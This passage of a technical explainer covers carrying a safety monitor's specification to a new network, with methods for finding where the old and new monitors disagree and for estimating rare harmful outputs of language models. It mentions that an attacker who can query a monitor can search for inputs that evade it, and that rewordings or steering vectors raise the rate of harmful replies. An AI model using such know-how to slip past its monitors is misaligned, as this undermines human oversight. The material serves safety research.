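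The search follows the gradient of d rather than d² because d is zero at every training reading in this example. The gradient of d² is 2d times the gradient of d, so it is also zero at those readings, and a search that followed it would never leave its starting point.

Words can't be changed gradually the way a reading can, so researchers use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score, and then try some of them. They can run the same kind of search on a specification carried between language models if both models can process the text.

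Nanda and colleagues searched for the images on which two networks differ most, and on those images the similarity of even robust networks fell below 0.1. Similarity in the worst case can therefore be much lower than the average. An attacker who can inspect or query a monitor can also search for inputs that get past it.

### Estimating how often a rare disagreement occurs

Finding one large gap doesn't show how common such gaps are. By the earlier rule for sample sizes, it takes about three million readings to have a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement that affects one reading in a million. *Importance sampling* can estimate the disagreement's frequency from far fewer readings.

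Let r(x) be the ordinary probability of input x, and s(x) its probability under another distribution in which disagreements are more common. The engineers draw n inputs from s and calculate

estimate = (1/n) Σ [r(x_i)/s(x_i)] F(x_i),

where F is 1 if the gap exceeds some tolerance and 0 otherwise. The ratio corrects for having picked unusual inputs too often.

Suppose one draw in ten from s is a disagreement, and each disagreement has a ratio of 0.00001. A thousand draws then contain about 100 disagreements, and the estimate is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10% of that value. Plain sampling would need about 110 million readings to be as precise.

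The estimate is reliable only if s covers every kind of disagreement. If s almost never produces slow pressure build-ups, a thousand draws will probably contain none, so the estimate will leave them out and the calculated standard error will still look small.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several such methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular target as its most likely next token. The targets had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually find no cases, and for the rarest targets it would find one in only about 1 of every 15,000 sets of 65,000 runs.

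The errors in the table depend on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The table uses a constant guess in place of plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Fit a normal curve to the model's scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombine activations from different inputs | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token treated separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
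| Importance sampling, whole input considered | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An estimate has an error of 1.48 if it is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high, and an error of 2.62 if it is 5.3 times too low or 36 times too high. So the best method was clearly better than a guess, but still rough. The error also varied with the type of text. For the four-layer model, the last method's error was 0.55 on one kind of prompt and 2.19 on Spanish words.

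Importance sampling has to find examples of the event, which isn't always possible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They try to estimate probabilities without finding examples by recombining activations. They split each activation vector into two parts and pair each first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples yield about 4.3 billion combinations. This gives accurate estimates only if the two parts are independent, and often they aren't.

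Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimates exactly zero for the rarest targets.

Their own method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes slightly altered copies, and repeats. If a tenth survive each round and the target appears after six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The alterations favour vectors that resemble ordinary ones, but this relies on a fitted description of ordinary vectors, and an error in that description would affect the estimate.

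When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the recombination method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Engineers might prefer overestimates at a plant where a missed explosion would be far worse than a needless inspection.

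In both papers the model always picks its top choice, so only the input is random. In normal use, a language model's replies to the same prompt also vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 313 harmful requests. The model's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply.

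To estimate such probabilities from fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used a steering vector to make the model give harmful replies more often, then reweighted the replies as in the formula above. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The plain estimates came from 10,000 replies, so they can't confirm probabilities much below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

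Estimates like these apply to deployment only if the test requests resemble the real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) relies on that assumption when it predicts how risk grows with the number of queries, and suggests building test sets from past usage. A more distant possibility is to estimate a network's average loss from its weights, without running examples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for networks with random weights, and the method would have to be extended to work on trained ones. The paper proposes using it in training to penalise dangerous events that ordinary training would never sample.

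### Choosing actions by the carried specification

In the cases discussed so far, an error in the carried specification matters about as often as the affected inputs occur. If a system uses the specification to choose between actions, errors that rate an action too highly matter more often, because the system is more likely to choose that action.

Small errors spread over all actions do limited damage. Suppose the true values of the possible actions have a standard deviation of 1, the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and both are independent and normally distributed. If the system picks the best-scoring of 100 actions, the chosen action's score averages 2.8 and its true value averages 2.2, which is not far below the 2.5 that choosing by the true values would give.

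Rare, large errors are much worse. Suppose the carried specification is right about 999 actions in 1,000 and gives the remaining one, which is dangerous, a score of 10. In a random test, this adds only about 0.01 to the average score. But no ordinary action is likely to score 10, so the system picks a dangerous action whenever one is available. With n actions to choose from, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

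| Actions compared | Chance of choosing a dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The specification and its test score are the same in every row. For small n, the expected harm is about npS instead of pS, so a better search for good actions increases the harm. Fluri and colleagues prove a more general result about the same danger in learned reward models.

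Suppose the plant's controller may use any setting that the carried specification permits, and output rises with pressure. If that specification responds to temperature, the controller will tend to run the vessel cold and at full pressure. No one needs to intend this, because those settings give the most output of any permitted.

Before deployment, the engineers can let the controller optimise in a simulator, then run the old specification on the settings it chose. The controller's search is another way to find large gaps, and it concentrates on the ones that would matter in use.

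### A fixed driving policy with new perception

In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested stitching in a simulated car. A perception network turns camera images and laser scans into a representation, and a separate policy uses it to drive. They replaced the perception network, kept the policy frozen, and fitted a map from the new network's representations to the old one's.

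One of the two maps was linear and was fitted by direct matching on 2,048 pairs of representations. The other was a 1×1 convolution trained to help the old perception decoder draw a labelled overhead view of the road. Neither was trained on the policy's actions, so the policy was a second readout of the old representation, as a carried specification would be.

The table gives two scores for each of three changes. *Overlap*, measured offline, is the average overlap between the regions in the decoder's road map and the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The *driving score*, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions, traffic violations and leaving the lane. The original system's driving score was 98.6.

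| Change to perception | Score | No map | Linear map | Convolutional map | Policy retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random start | Overlap | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.56 | – |
| | Driving | 34.9 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Different sensors | Overlap | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.54 | – |
| | Driving | 15.3 | 43.8 | 91.2 | 97.6 |
| Trained on real streets | Overlap | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.50 | – |
| | Driving | 34.8 | 35.6 | 89.9 | 35.1 |

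The convolutional map restored most of the driving ability in all three cases, which shows that a map trained on one readout can work well for another. But the road map task is much more detailed than "alarm or no alarm" and contains much of what a driver needs to know.

The offline overlap score did not reliably predict driving performance. With perception trained on real streets, the linear map doubled the overlap but raised the driving score by less than one point, and the car completed only 37% of its route, compared with 45% with no map. The convolutional map raised the overlap by a further 0.11, and the driving score rose by 54 points.

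Li and colleagues say that larger changes require a more expressive map than a linear one. But their 1×1 convolution is itself linear and has only 1,024 weights. The two maps also differed in training objective and apparently in the type of representation they were applied to, and either could explain the difference in results.

The retrained policy's score of 35.1 in the last case is also surprising, because the convolutional map reached 89.9 with the same perception network. The representation must therefore have contained enough information to drive well. As with failed stitches, poor results after training don't show that the information is missing.

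Li and colleagues did not score rare events separately. Every driving test was a right turn without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic. A driving score of 89.9 could reflect a few serious collisions or many minor faults, so checking a specification such as "never hit a pedestrian" would require a separate count of pedestrian collisions.

The test goes beyond a fixed set of images because each action affects the next image. A small steering error can bring the car to a position that was rare in the map's training data. But the policy was fixed and didn't search for actions that score too highly under the mapped representation, so the results give little evidence of how well the map would work under optimisation.

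### When a search finds nothing, or finds nonsense

A search that finds no large gap is weak evidence that none exists. The search may have stopped at a local maximum, or started where the scores hardly respond to small changes. If each run has a 1% chance of reaching a particular failure, there is still a 37% chance that 100 independent runs all miss it, and nobody knows the real chance per run. The engineers can get some idea of it by deliberately damaging a copy of the map, such as by deleting its danger coordinate, and checking whether the search finds the fault.

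A large gap doesn't always mean the map is wrong. A search over all possible readings tends to end up at inputs that resemble noise, where the old probe's score may be meaningless. But if the engineers restrict A to readings they have already seen, they exclude the unfamiliar accidents they are looking for. A reasonable compromise is to use a simulator that allows any physically possible state of the plant, as far as the simulator can be trusted.

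Some situations have no correct translation. Suppose the new network has a hydrogen sensor and the old one doesn't. The old network represents a hydrogen leak as normal operation, so the old specification leaves the plant running. A carried specification that does the same has a gap of zero, and one that shuts the plant down has a large gap, although the engineers would probably want the shutdown. The old specification doesn't cover hydrogen leaks, so someone has to decide how to handle them.

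When the old specification is in doubt, people also have to judge which score is right. They can do that for a cold vessel at full pressure. But when a faked camera image hides the diamond, the image would fool them, and they would side with whichever specification's score reflected the same error.
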